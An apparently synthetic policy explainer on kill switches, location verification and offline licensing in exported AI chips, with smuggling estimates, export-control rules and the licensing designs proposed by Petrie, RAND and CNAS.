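# Kill switches and remote disablement in exported AI chips: security benefits and commercial costs

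## What counts as a kill switch in an AI chip

Remote disablement of an AI chip is any means by which someone other than the operator can stop or slow the chip after its sale. A kill switch is one form, in which someone sends the chip a command and it stops. Some researchers and policymakers want such controls in the advanced chips that American companies sell abroad, so that a smuggled chip would be worth little to whoever ends up with it. Opponents answer that foreign buyers will not trust a chip that another government can turn off. The two sides often argue about different things, because people use "kill switch" for several features that work differently, including one that cannot stop a chip.

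### AI chips and the rules on selling them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for training and running AI models. Most of the chips in this debate are graphics processing units (GPUs) for data centres, made by the US company Nvidia. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces modern deep learning to around 2010 to 2012, when researchers began to train AI systems on GPUs. Training a leading model now often takes thousands of these chips in one data centre.

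The same paper explains why governments find chips convenient to control. An AI model needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are files that anyone can copy. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies can make, so a government has some hope of keeping them from particular users.

The United States does this through export controls, which are rules that ban or license the sale of a good to certain countries, users or uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs them. Its main restrictions on advanced AI chips for China date from October 2022 and October 2023. Sellers need a licence for chips above a performance threshold, and BIS can refuse it, grant it, or grant it with conditions.

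Under a January 2026 rule, BIS considers applications to sell a chip to China or Macau case by case if the chip stays under two limits. Its "total processing performance" (peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles) must be below 21,000, and its memory must move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits. According to Newsday, the conditions include a third-party review of the chips before export and an adequate supply for buyers in the United States.

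Export rules depend on the buyer as well as the destination. Quartz (2026) reported BIS's position that, since 2023, sellers have needed a licence to send chips anywhere outside the United States if the chips are for a company headquartered in China or its subsidiary. Buyers in friendlier countries face conditions too. Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* that in November 2025 the department approved up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each for Humain of Saudi Arabia and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, provided that both companies meet security and reporting requirements.

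An export licence determines who may buy a chip, but it doesn't stop anyone from moving it afterwards. Diversion is the movement of a chip to a country or user that its export authorisation does not cover, for instance when a dealer in Southeast Asia buys servers lawfully and ships them on to China. It is no longer disputed that this happens. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), he added that the problem was too complex for any company to stop alone. By then, BIS had begun requiring licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where it sees an unusually high risk of diversion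 (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

A Chinese company can also get around the rules without any diversion, by renting time over the internet on a chip that stays in the country where the seller shipped it. BIS's November 2026 rules aim to close this route as well, according to *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026).

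All of these rules assume that someone can find out where a chip is and who is using it after it is sold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and noted that the controls themselves provide no way to do this. Proposals to build the check or the penalty into the chip respond to that gap.

### Five features that people call kill switches

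| Feature | Who acts | What the chip does | Does the owner know? | Does it need a network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | The operator runs the check; a regulator or seller reads the result | Returns signed replies and keeps running as before | Yes, if the operator installs the software | Yes, during each check |
| Kill switch (command to stop) | Whoever holds the switch sends a command | Stops when the command arrives | Only if the seller discloses it | Yes, at the moment of the command |
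| Offline licence | The issuer renews a permission, or declines to | Runs until the permission runs out, then slows or stops | Yes, because the operator has to obtain renewals | Not between renewals |
| Geofencing | Nobody, once someone has set the permitted area | Stops after a failed location check | Only if the seller discloses it | Yes, for the location check |
| Backdoor | Whoever holds the hidden access | Whatever the access allows, from leaking data to stopping | No | Usually |

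Location verification is the mildest of these, because a failed check only produces a report, and a person then has to decide what to do about it. In the usual proposal, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. In practice it is nearer, because cables and routers slow the signal down. Nvidia has built software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay on messages to Nvidia's own servers, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. Reuters' *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025)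 cited software experts who thought the company could do this without weakening its chips' security.

The signature matters as much as the timing. Without it, an operator could leave one chip in Malaysia to answer on behalf of another in Shenzhen. The technique that prevents this is attestation, a cryptographic proof by which a chip shows its identity and the software it runs. That includes its firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls the chip. Nvidia set out the steps in May 2026 for Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data-centre chips:

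1. A program on the customer's server collects measurements from the GPU.
2. The GPU signs them, using a certificate stored on the device.
3. An Nvidia service compares them with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail.

The attestation works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Older Hopper chips, including the H200, get the monitoring without attestation.

A kill switch needs a command to stop a chip, while an offline licence can disable or slow one without any command, though people treat the two as the same thing. A chip with a kill switch runs until the command arrives, so a smuggler can largely avoid the switch by keeping the chip off the internet. An offline licence is a signed digital permission that lets the chip run for a limited time or amount of work. When it runs out, the chip slows or stops automatically, much as a dead man's switch brakes a train if the driver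 lets go. The smuggler then has to get a new licence to restore the chip's normal operation.

Even specialists do not always distinguish kill switches from licences. Ansari lists a design by the researcher James Petrie under "hardware kill switches", but it is effectively a licence, because thousands of small circuits across the chip each need periodic authorisation to keep working. An expired licence also need not disable a chip completely. In a scheme from RAND, an American research institute, the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance, so a training run that should take a month would take more than eight years.

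Geofencing combines a location check with one of these ways of stopping a chip. A lenient version disables a chip only if the check finds it outside the permitted area, so a smuggler can defeat it by preventing the check. A strict version, which Ansari calls "region locking", disables any chip whose location nobody can verify. This disables a smuggled chip even if the smuggler disconnects it, but it also disables chips in a lawful data centre whose connection fails.

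Unlike the other four terms, "backdoor" describes how the access came to be there, not what it does. Taipei Times (2025) gave the ordinary definition, a hidden way of getting past a device's normal security controls. A backdoor may copy data without ever disabling the chip. A kill switch is a backdoor if it is undisclosed, but not if the seller documents it and writes it into the contract. It is harder to tell whether a buyer consented to the switch than whether they knew about it, because a buyer may read about it in the contract and dislike it but have no other supplier.

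It also matters who controls the switch. California has required smartphones to have a kill switch since 2015, and few owners mind, because they control it and use it to disable a stolen phone. In an exported AI chip, the seller or a foreign government would control the switch and might use it against the owner. Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a company post from August 2025, rejects the comparison with phones for this reason.

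### How a supplier can weaken a product without a switch

Even if a chip has no off-switch, its buyer still depends on the company that made it, and sometimes on the company that houses it.

Users depend most on the supplier when they access chips through the cloud. Many users of AI chips rent them, often from a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. The provider can suspend an account or cut the number of chips a customer may use, and Ansari notes that providers already do so routinely. For the customer, the effect is much the same as a kill switch. But a provider can cut off access only to chips it controls, and a customer can look for another provider in a country with looser rules.

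Buyers who own their chips also depend on the supplier, but losing its support would harm them gradually rather than halt a data centre overnight. Nvidia says its software support includes diagnostics, performance monitoring, bug reporting and timely patching. If a supplier withholds updates, known security holes stay open and new AI software may not run on the old system. If it withholds repairs and spare parts, a large fleet shrinks as chips fail. If a software licence lapses, the customer may lose a program it relies on, even though the chip still works.

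A supplier that controls future deliveries can also get a good deal of cooperation without touching the hardware already in place. Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that neoclouds outside the United States must use Fleet Intelligence. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly promise to adopt the tool if that helped its customers get approved for chips.

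These pressures fall on the wrong people if the aim is to stop smuggling. Lawful customers have support contracts, repair channels and pending orders to lose, while people running diverted chips have probably learned to manage without support or repairs. A working off-switch in the hardware would reach both groups, which is why it appeals to security officials and why lawful buyers object to it.

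Firmware does not fit neatly into either category. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100 checks at start-up that its firmware carries a valid signature. This is a sensible defence against tampering, but it also lets whoever controls the signing key decide what firmware the chip will accept. A supplier could in principle sign an update that slows the chip down, without needing a special circuit. The operator would have to install the update and could refuse, but if the operator installed it without knowing what it contained, this would be remote disablement through a backdoor. Even if a supplier truthfully says that its hardware contains no kill switch, a cautious buyer might therefore still want to ask about firmware.

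### What chips on the market contain

Nvidia said in its August 2025 post that its GPUs have no kill switches or backdoors, and repeated this in December 2025 when it introduced the monitoring software that became Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia has an interest in denying that they exist, and documents alone cannot confirm the denial because a hidden function would not appear in them. But the denial is specific and public, and Nvidia has much to lose if it is false.

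Fleet Intelligence counts as location verification, not a kill switch. Its agent only reads data and cannot change how a GPU is configured, and customers can inspect the agent's source code. Nvidia offered the software as an option in December 2025. Under the November 2026 policy, Nvidia requires neoclouds outside the United States to use it, so that they can verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. The announcement does not mention any power to disable anything. The tool covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, a small number given that the approvals for Humain and G42 alone allowed up to 70,000. A bipartisan bill in Congress in 2025 would likewise require location verification, and Export Compliance Daily (2025) noted that it would not mandate kill switches.

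According to the public record, chips that stop working without permission exist only as proposals. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed "hardware-based remote enforcement" as one example of how a government might use computing power, but said they disagreed among themselves about which of their examples were desirable. Two years later, Ansari classed hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. Ansari classed a simpler licence scheme, which reuses security features already in commercial chips, as "near-term", though it would not withstand a government with physical access to the chip.

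Neither that review nor Nvidia's accounts of its own products mention an exported accelerator sold with an off-switch of either kind. The closest commercial product is Intel On Demand, which uses licences to unlock features of a processor. RAND cited it as a parallel to its own proposal. It shows that a chipmaker can tie a chip's functions to a licence and still find customers, but those customers were paying to turn features on. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop full on-chip controls, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use.

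## Deciding which security problem an off-switch is meant to solve

The value of an off-switch depends on the threat. Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, named chip smuggling, third-country intermediaries and remote access in a single sentence when he opened the hearing of 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). These problems need different remedies, because a smuggled chip is in the wrong country but a chip that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia is where its seller shipped it. Other threats include theft, a lawful buyer breaking its terms after delivery, and a friendly government turning hostile after the chips arrive.

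### How many chips smugglers take to China

Smuggling is the best documented of these threats, though estimates of its scale have very wide ranges. The widely quoted figure of 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024 is the median result of a simulation in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

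The researchers modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and ship them on. In the other, smugglers set up a working cloud company abroad as a front, buy in bulk from server makers and send part of the purchase to China. Some of the model's inputs are unknown, such as how many fronts exist and how much each one orders, so the researchers gave each a range of plausible values, based on reported cases where they could. They then had a computer draw from those ranges many times, which produced totals from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips.

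CNAS's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the AI training compute China acquired in 2024, but the share could have been as low as 1%, which would be a nuisance, or as high as 40%, which would be a serious failure of the controls. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The stock that sellers claimed to hold implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS called this data patchy and probably unreliable, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate.

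The estimate is also far higher than the previous one. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring in hundreds of chips that year, or possibly the low thousands. Smuggling probably did grow a lot, since the United States tightened its controls in October 2023 and press investigations in 2024 found a busy market. But the gap between the two estimates isn't a growth rate, because the earlier one was a guess based on very little information and the later one came from a model.

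A later estimate is higher still. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, put the total through the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This unit counts each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100. The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. In actual chips, the medians were 169,000 for 2024, fairly close to the CNAS figure, and 280,000 for 2025.

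Epoch estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted the total down for allegations that might be false or overstated and up for undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the likely sales of each. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 and the second about 700,000.

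The two results are close, but they rely more on other work and on guesswork than they appear to. The Chinese side borrows heavily from the CNAS model. The export side depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch assumed was about 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion. Epoch acknowledged that the total would be very different if the true share were 10% or 80%.

### What individual cases add

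About half the chips on Epoch's list of alleged diversions come from one case. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to divert servers to China. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced two arrests and named the third defendant as a fugitive.

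News reports usually call this a $2.5 billion case. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, that is how much prosecutors allege an intermediary, "Company-1" in the indictment, spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors explicitly allege that the defendants diverted about $510 million worth of servers to China in three weeks of April and May 2025. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers ordered at the defendants' direction went to China, so Epoch AI modelled the total value diverted there as between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

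C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, looked for smuggled chips in public records and published its results in September. It found three routes:

- **Universities and research institutes.** Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 showed at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, inside larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry.
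- **Transshipment.** Trade data for 2023 to 2025 showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
- **Unclear ownership.** Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, has owners who may have ties to China.

The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, and C4ADS did not claim that the company diverted all of it. The chips C4ADS traced to Chinese buyers or shipments were worth about $15 million, less than 1% of the sum in the Super Micro case. C4ADS said its findings almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in the documents. Its work is better evidence of the routes and buyers than of the total diverted.

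Megaspeed also shows how hard it is to account for chips after a sale. Epoch AI, drawing on press reports, noted that the company had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The remaining 50,000 or so may be in China or somewhere nobody has checked. Huang told the Senate in writing that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would keep investigating.

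Huang's spoken admission that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips matters mainly because he had said in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Caro recalled in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Huang gave no estimate of the scale, but he did explain how Nvidia loses track of its chips. It sells them to computer makers, which build them into servers and supply data centres and cloud companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026). Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how much billing locations differ from shipping destinations. In its 2025 financial year, Caro noted, customers billed in Singapore brought in 18% of revenue, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 2%.

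### What an off-switch adds against each threat

| Threat | Where the chip is | Would a location check reveal it? | What an off-switch could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggling through third countries | In a forbidden country | Yes, or the chip stops replying | Reaches chips that are already beyond US law |
| Theft | Wherever the thief takes it | Yes, but the owner already knows | Makes stolen chips harder to sell |
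| Lawful buyer who breaks its terms | Often where it should be | Only if the buyer moves the chip | A penalty that affects chips already delivered |
| Friendly state that turns hostile | Where it should be | No | Stops chips that no contract or court can reach |
| Chinese company renting abroad | Where it should be | No | Cuts off a data centre that defies the rules |

**Smuggling through third countries.** The seller's first difficulty is finding out which chips have been smuggled. When Super Micro's compliance team planned an inspection, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, non-working copies of the real ones. A location check that required a signature from a key inside each chip would have helped here, because a dummy can't produce that signature. The check would not have needed any power to disable the chips.

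Inspections could also detect smuggling without new hardware. CNAS proposed in 2023 that BIS keep a register of exported chips and ask owners, at short notice, to post in a few chosen at random. Suppose smugglers have taken 10,000 of 1 million exported chips. Each pick then has a 1% chance of landing on a smuggled chip, and the chance that none of 229 picks does is 0.99 to the power of 229, or about 10%. So 229 inspections would give BIS a 90% chance of detecting smuggling on that scale. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. CNAS estimated that a programme able to handle 30,000 inspections a year would cost $10 million to $12 million annually.

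Tighter controls on distribution and shipping can also make chips harder to smuggle. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommended certifying distributors, using approved shipping companies and replacing paper waybills with digital ones.

None of these measures affects a chip that has already reached China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, as Epoch AI pointed out, so the police and courts won't seize them. An off-switch could still disable them.

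How well an off-switch would stop diverted chips depends on the kind of switch. Someone has to discover a diversion before they can send a stop command. In the Super Micro case, the servers allegedly left in April and May 2025, and the charges came in March 2026. If officials had waited for the charges, the chips would have had ten months of use. Officials could have acted sooner, since BIS had put a hold on shipments to the intermediary well before the charges. But the command would still have had to reach machines whose operators had a strong reason to keep them off the internet. An offline licence avoids both problems if the issuer renews it only for chips that prove where they are, because a diverted chip stops when its licence expires, without a command and even if nobody has noticed that it is missing.

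Disablement is well suited to theft. A data centre that loses a shipment of chips knows at once, wants them disabled, and can give the seller the serial numbers. It also won't help the thief get around the switch. However, a simple stop command would still fail if the thief kept the chips offline.

Theft is a weak argument for the switches now under discussion. The owner could hold the switch or ask the seller to use it, so no government would need power over the chip. None of the smuggling estimates gives a separate figure for theft, and the large cases on Epoch's list mostly involve companies that bought chips openly and then sent them on.

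**A lawful buyer might break its terms** by obtaining chips for its own research and later reselling them or letting a forbidden customer use them. The case becomes smuggling if the buyer moves the chips, but chips that stay in place will still pass a location check.

The usual penalties for a buyer that breaks its terms restrict future purchases. BIS can put the buyer on its Entity List, a register of organisations that need a licence to receive American goods, and the seller can cancel future deliveries. Either would hurt a company that needs more chips next year, but a company that already has all the chips it wants can put up with both for a long time. Of the three penalties, only an off-switch would stop the machines it is misusing. The switch would make punishment faster, but someone would first have to establish that the buyer had broken its terms, and the switch does little to help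 with that because the chip has no record of the contract.

A friendly government could turn hostile by seizing a data centre full of American chips or by changing sides in a dispute with the United States. In the Gulf, this could put the chips approved for Humain and G42 at risk. The United States would already know exactly where the chips were, so a location check would add no information.

Cutting off spare parts would work slowly. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of A100 chips in demanding data centres fail each year. At that rate, a government that received no replacements would still have about 86% of its chips after three years. An off-switch would in principle add the most here, because no other measure in this debate could stop those chips quickly without force.

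The switch would also face its most capable opponent in this case. A hostile government would have the hardware, the engineers, and legal power over the staff who run the machines. Ansari's "near-term" licence scheme would not withstand such a government, leaving only designs that still need years of research. Because nobody can know in advance which friendly countries will turn hostile, the switch would have to be in all of their chips.

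### Chinese companies that rent chips abroad

Renting is the clearest example of what a location check can miss. A data centre in Malaysia could lawfully import 2,000 Nvidia chips and rent them to a developer in China, which would send its training data over the internet and download the finished model. The chips would never leave the building, so they would pass every location check. They would also pass attestation, but neither check covers the customer's identity.

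The data centre may not know who the customer is. The name on the contract might be a Singapore subsidiary or a shell company, and the Chinese parent might appear only in ownership records. Finding out requires checking contracts, payments, company registers and how much computing power each customer uses.

For years US rules focused on where chips went and who received them. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI wrote that Chinese customers could generally rent chips overseas, subject to some screening, and left such rentals out of its smuggling estimate. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for an export control.

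Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau decides each application case by case. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

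Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, puts the threshold for "significant" computing power at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of speed that BIS also uses for single chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them, well below the thousands of chips that developers use to train a leading model. An operator can't avoid the limit by splitting the chips between buildings if it networks the sites to work as one, because the rule adds linked data centres together. A Chinese company could still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected providers, but it would struggle to combine them in one large training run.

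The rule also covers a change of customers after the sale. If a data centre imports chips for local clients and later begins to serve a Chinese developer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if that owner or operator had no part in the original export. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thought some of the rule's claims about the legality of those earlier arrangements could be challenged.

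The same rule introduced the licence requirement for the five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, as Stan noted in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

All of this relies on people checking customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns or controls the companies they deal with. An off-switch couldn't replace that work, because whoever held the switch would need the results to decide whether to use it.

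Once the investigation is done, a cooperative provider can close the customer's account. A hardware switch would matter only if the provider refused. Even then, stopping the chips would also cut off any lawful customers who shared them, and the Chinese developer could look for another provider. The switch has some value as a threat, since a provider with hundreds of millions of dollars in chips would not want to lose them. But the threat of being denied future chips is already strong for a growing company.

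### Whether disablement would make smuggling unprofitable

Supporters of off-switches hope that the threat of disablement will deter smuggling, so that the switches are rarely used. If buyers expect smuggled chips to be disabled, they won't pay for them, and smugglers will stop selling them.

Smugglers earn enough to take risks. CNAS estimated that three reported cases brought in about $140 million in profit, while BIS had about $55 million a year to enforce all its export controls. Epoch AI put black-market prices in China at roughly 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charges.

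At those prices, a switch could make smuggling unprofitable without working every time. As a rough example, suppose a smuggler buys a server for $300,000 and can normally sell it for $600,000. If buyers think there is a 50% chance that it will stop working as soon as it arrives, a buyer who cares only about the average outcome will pay at most $300,000, and the smuggler earns nothing. If the normal black-market price is only $450,000, a one-in-three chance is enough. Shipping, bribes and the risk of prison would lower these thresholds further.

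Several things would limit how much an off-switch deters smuggling. Few chips would stop on the day they arrived, and a buyer who got one year from a chip with a four-year useful life would lose at most three quarters of its value. If the switch made working chips scarcer in China, their price would rise, giving smugglers more reason to find chips that still worked. Some buyers would also care less about price. The universities that C4ADS identified have ties to the defence industry, and their budgets may not depend on getting good value for each chip.

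The closest real evidence comes from stolen smartphones. Thieves used to sell them to criminal groups for resale, and a lock that the owner could trigger remotely was supposed to end that market. Minnesota was the first US state to pass a law requiring one. California's law, in force from July 2015, went further by requiring that the lock be on by default and survive a reinstallation of the operating system. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, at first opposed such laws because it feared that hackers would abuse the lock, but later supported them.

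Smartphone theft in San Francisco fell by 50% between 2013 and 2017. That fits the theory that kill switches deter theft, but it is weaker evidence than supporters of chip switches might like. California's kill-switch law came into force about halfway through the period, so some of the fall may have come before it. Changes in policing, a general fall in street crime or lower prices for used phones could also have contributed. If 2013 was an unusually bad year, some decline was likely anyway. A careful test would compare San Francisco with similar cities that had no such law, or phone theft with the theft of other valuables, but a single figure for one city doesn't allow either comparison.

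Even if the locks caused the whole decline, chips differ from phones in ways that mostly make a switch less effective. A phone's owner learns of the theft within hours and wants to use the lock. In a typical diversion, the chip's last lawful owner is working with the smuggler and reports nothing, and the person who wants the chip disabled is an official in another country who may not find out for months.

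Being offline also limits a smuggled chip much less than a stolen phone. Most people who buy a stolen phone will eventually connect it and expose it to the lock, because it is of little use otherwise, but a training cluster can run on a closed network. Buyers of smuggled chips also have more resources and more reason to attack the lock. A company with 5,000 smuggled chips might pay a team of engineers to defeat it, since the same method could unlock all of them, while someone with one stolen phone would not.

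Honest chip owners would also have less reason to want the switch than phone owners have to leave their lock on. If a foreign government holds the switch, it protects chip owners from thieves only if that government agrees to help, and the government might use it in a political dispute or by mistake. Chip owners might therefore be glad to see someone break it.

Finally, California's lock was on by default, so a thief had to assume that any new phone would have it. Switches would take years to become that common in chips, even if work on them began now. Until then, smugglers could keep trading older chips without switches, which would probably rise in price.

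## Designing a chip that stops without a valid licence

The off-switch that could reach chips soonest is offline licensing, which a chipmaker could add to existing AI chips through a firmware update. RAND and CNAS each proposed such licences in January 2024, as one idea among several. Petrie (2024) then worked out the steps in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*.

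### From signing key to expiry

Licensing requires each chip to have an identity number that its owner can read but can't easily change. The issuer, which Petrie assumed would be a regulator, signs licences with a cryptographic private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature is genuine but can't forge one. The chip stores the public key in its firmware, which the chipmaker signs as a whole, so an owner who swapped in a different public key would invalidate the chipmaker's signature.

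A licence is a small signed file that contains the number of the chip it is for, its own serial number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a processor's work. Petrie's sample licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a data-centre GPU, would use them up in just under a week.

The chip handles the licence as follows:

1. When the chip starts, it checks the chipmaker's signature on the firmware. Altered firmware doesn't load.
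2. The firmware looks for a licence in the chip's permanent memory. It checks the regulator's signature, confirms that the licence is for this chip, and makes sure the allowance is a sensible figure (a negative one would fail).
3. It compares the licence's serial number with the highest one the chip has already used. If the new number isn't higher, it rejects the licence.
4. If the licence passes, the firmware records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter. The chip then runs normally.
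5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero the chip halts, and the firmware looks for another licence.
6. If there isn't one, the chip returns an error message and does no computing until its owner supplies a new licence.

An owner can load several licences in advance, so that the chip moves from one to the next without a pause.

The third step prevents an owner from using one licence for ever, but it depends on a record that the owner can't rewrite. Ordinary flash memory isn't suitable because an owner could copy its contents, use a licence, and then restore the copy, erasing the record of that use. Petrie proposes recording each licence in electronic fuses, tiny links that can't be repaired once the chip burns them.

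Existing chips may not have many spare fuses. Petrie guessed tens or hundreds. If each licence burns one fuse, monthly licences over five years need 60 and weekly licences need about 260, so a chip with 100 spare fuses couldn't take weekly licences for the full five years. Restarts use up more fuses, because the meter loses its balance whenever the chip loses power and the chip then needs a fresh licence.

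A chip without enough fuses could instead generate a random number each time it starts and put it in a request, and the issuer would sign a reply to that number. An old reply won't match the new number, so the chip needs no record of past licences, but the owner has to contact the issuer after every restart.

The design also has to block old firmware, since an owner could otherwise reinstall a version from before licensing. The chip stores the number of the oldest version it will accept, and that number can only go up. Nvidia's documentation for the H100 lists this rollback protection. Petrie inferred that the H100 has the kind of memory the design needs, though the documentation doesn't give the amount of free space.

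### What RAND and CNAS proposed

RAND's scheme has the same basic parts: a licence, a meter and a limit on the chip when the licence runs out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) summarises the scheme; Gabriel Kulp worked on both papers. RAND left open whether the meter should measure arithmetic operations, memory traffic, traffic between chips, energy or clock cycles.

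A bigger difference from Petrie's design is that RAND's chip would drop to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expired, instead of halting. At that rate, 5,000 expired chips would perform like 50 working ones. Ansari reports that RAND would build the meter from performance counters already in the H100, adding logic to compare the count with the licence. That makes it the cheapest form of on-chip metering. Ansari also thought it the weakest against a determined opponent, because the counters exist for debugging and firmware can access them.

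RAND also proposed a "Fixed Set", which would limit a chip without stopping it. The chip could exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. A smuggler could still run a diverted chip but couldn't wire it into a new training cluster. This protection may not last, because start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari.

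CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed a dedicated security module on every high-performance data-centre chip. The module would check for a current operating licence and for current firmware and software, and would stop the chip from running if any of these was missing. CNAS wanted the software check so that owners would have to install security fixes. Owners can normally decline an update they suspect will slow the chip down, but under this design the chip would stop if they did.

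To give chipmakers a reason to agree, CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department promise them access to export markets in return for specific security features. The department could, for example, agree not to extend controls to new countries, or relax its presumption against licences for lower-risk customers in China.

| Proposal | What the chip counts | What happens without a licence | Where the check takes place |
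|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie, 2024 | Clock cycles | The chip halts | Firmware on existing chips |
| RAND, 2024 | Left open, with several options | Performance falls to 1% | Existing counters plus new logic |
| CNAS, 2024 | Left open; the issuer renews the licence periodically | A security module blocks the chip | Firmware at first, then a hardened module |

Intel On Demand, which RAND cited as a parallel, is a good technical precedent because Intel put much of what offline licensing needs into a server processor that companies could buy. Intel's developer notes describe an attestation service that authenticates the processor and checks its firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial Software Defined Silicon initiative* describes two kinds of licence, one permanent and one that charged by use.

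Intel's pay-to-unlock scheme for server processors is poor evidence that buyers will accept licensed chips. Intel archived the project's public code in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware doubted that the service had ever taken off. Server customers complained that Intel was charging them twice for circuits already inside the processors they had bought. The newer Granite Rapids processors don't include the scheme, according to HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model*. An earlier Intel scheme, which sold activation codes to unlock extra features on a single processor model, also closed quickly after a hostile reception, according to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*.

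Those customers objected to a fairly mild lock. Intel On Demand locked only extras, such as accelerators for compression and encryption, so a customer who didn't pay still had a working processor. A customer could pay once and never need Intel's permission again. An export licence on an AI chip would cover the whole chip and need repeated renewal.

### Why a licence works on a chip that is never online

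A smuggler can escape a stop command by keeping the chip offline. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, gives this as the reason to build an off-switch around licences. A chip with an expiring licence must receive a new one to keep running, so if a smuggler blocks all messages, the chip stops when its licence expires.

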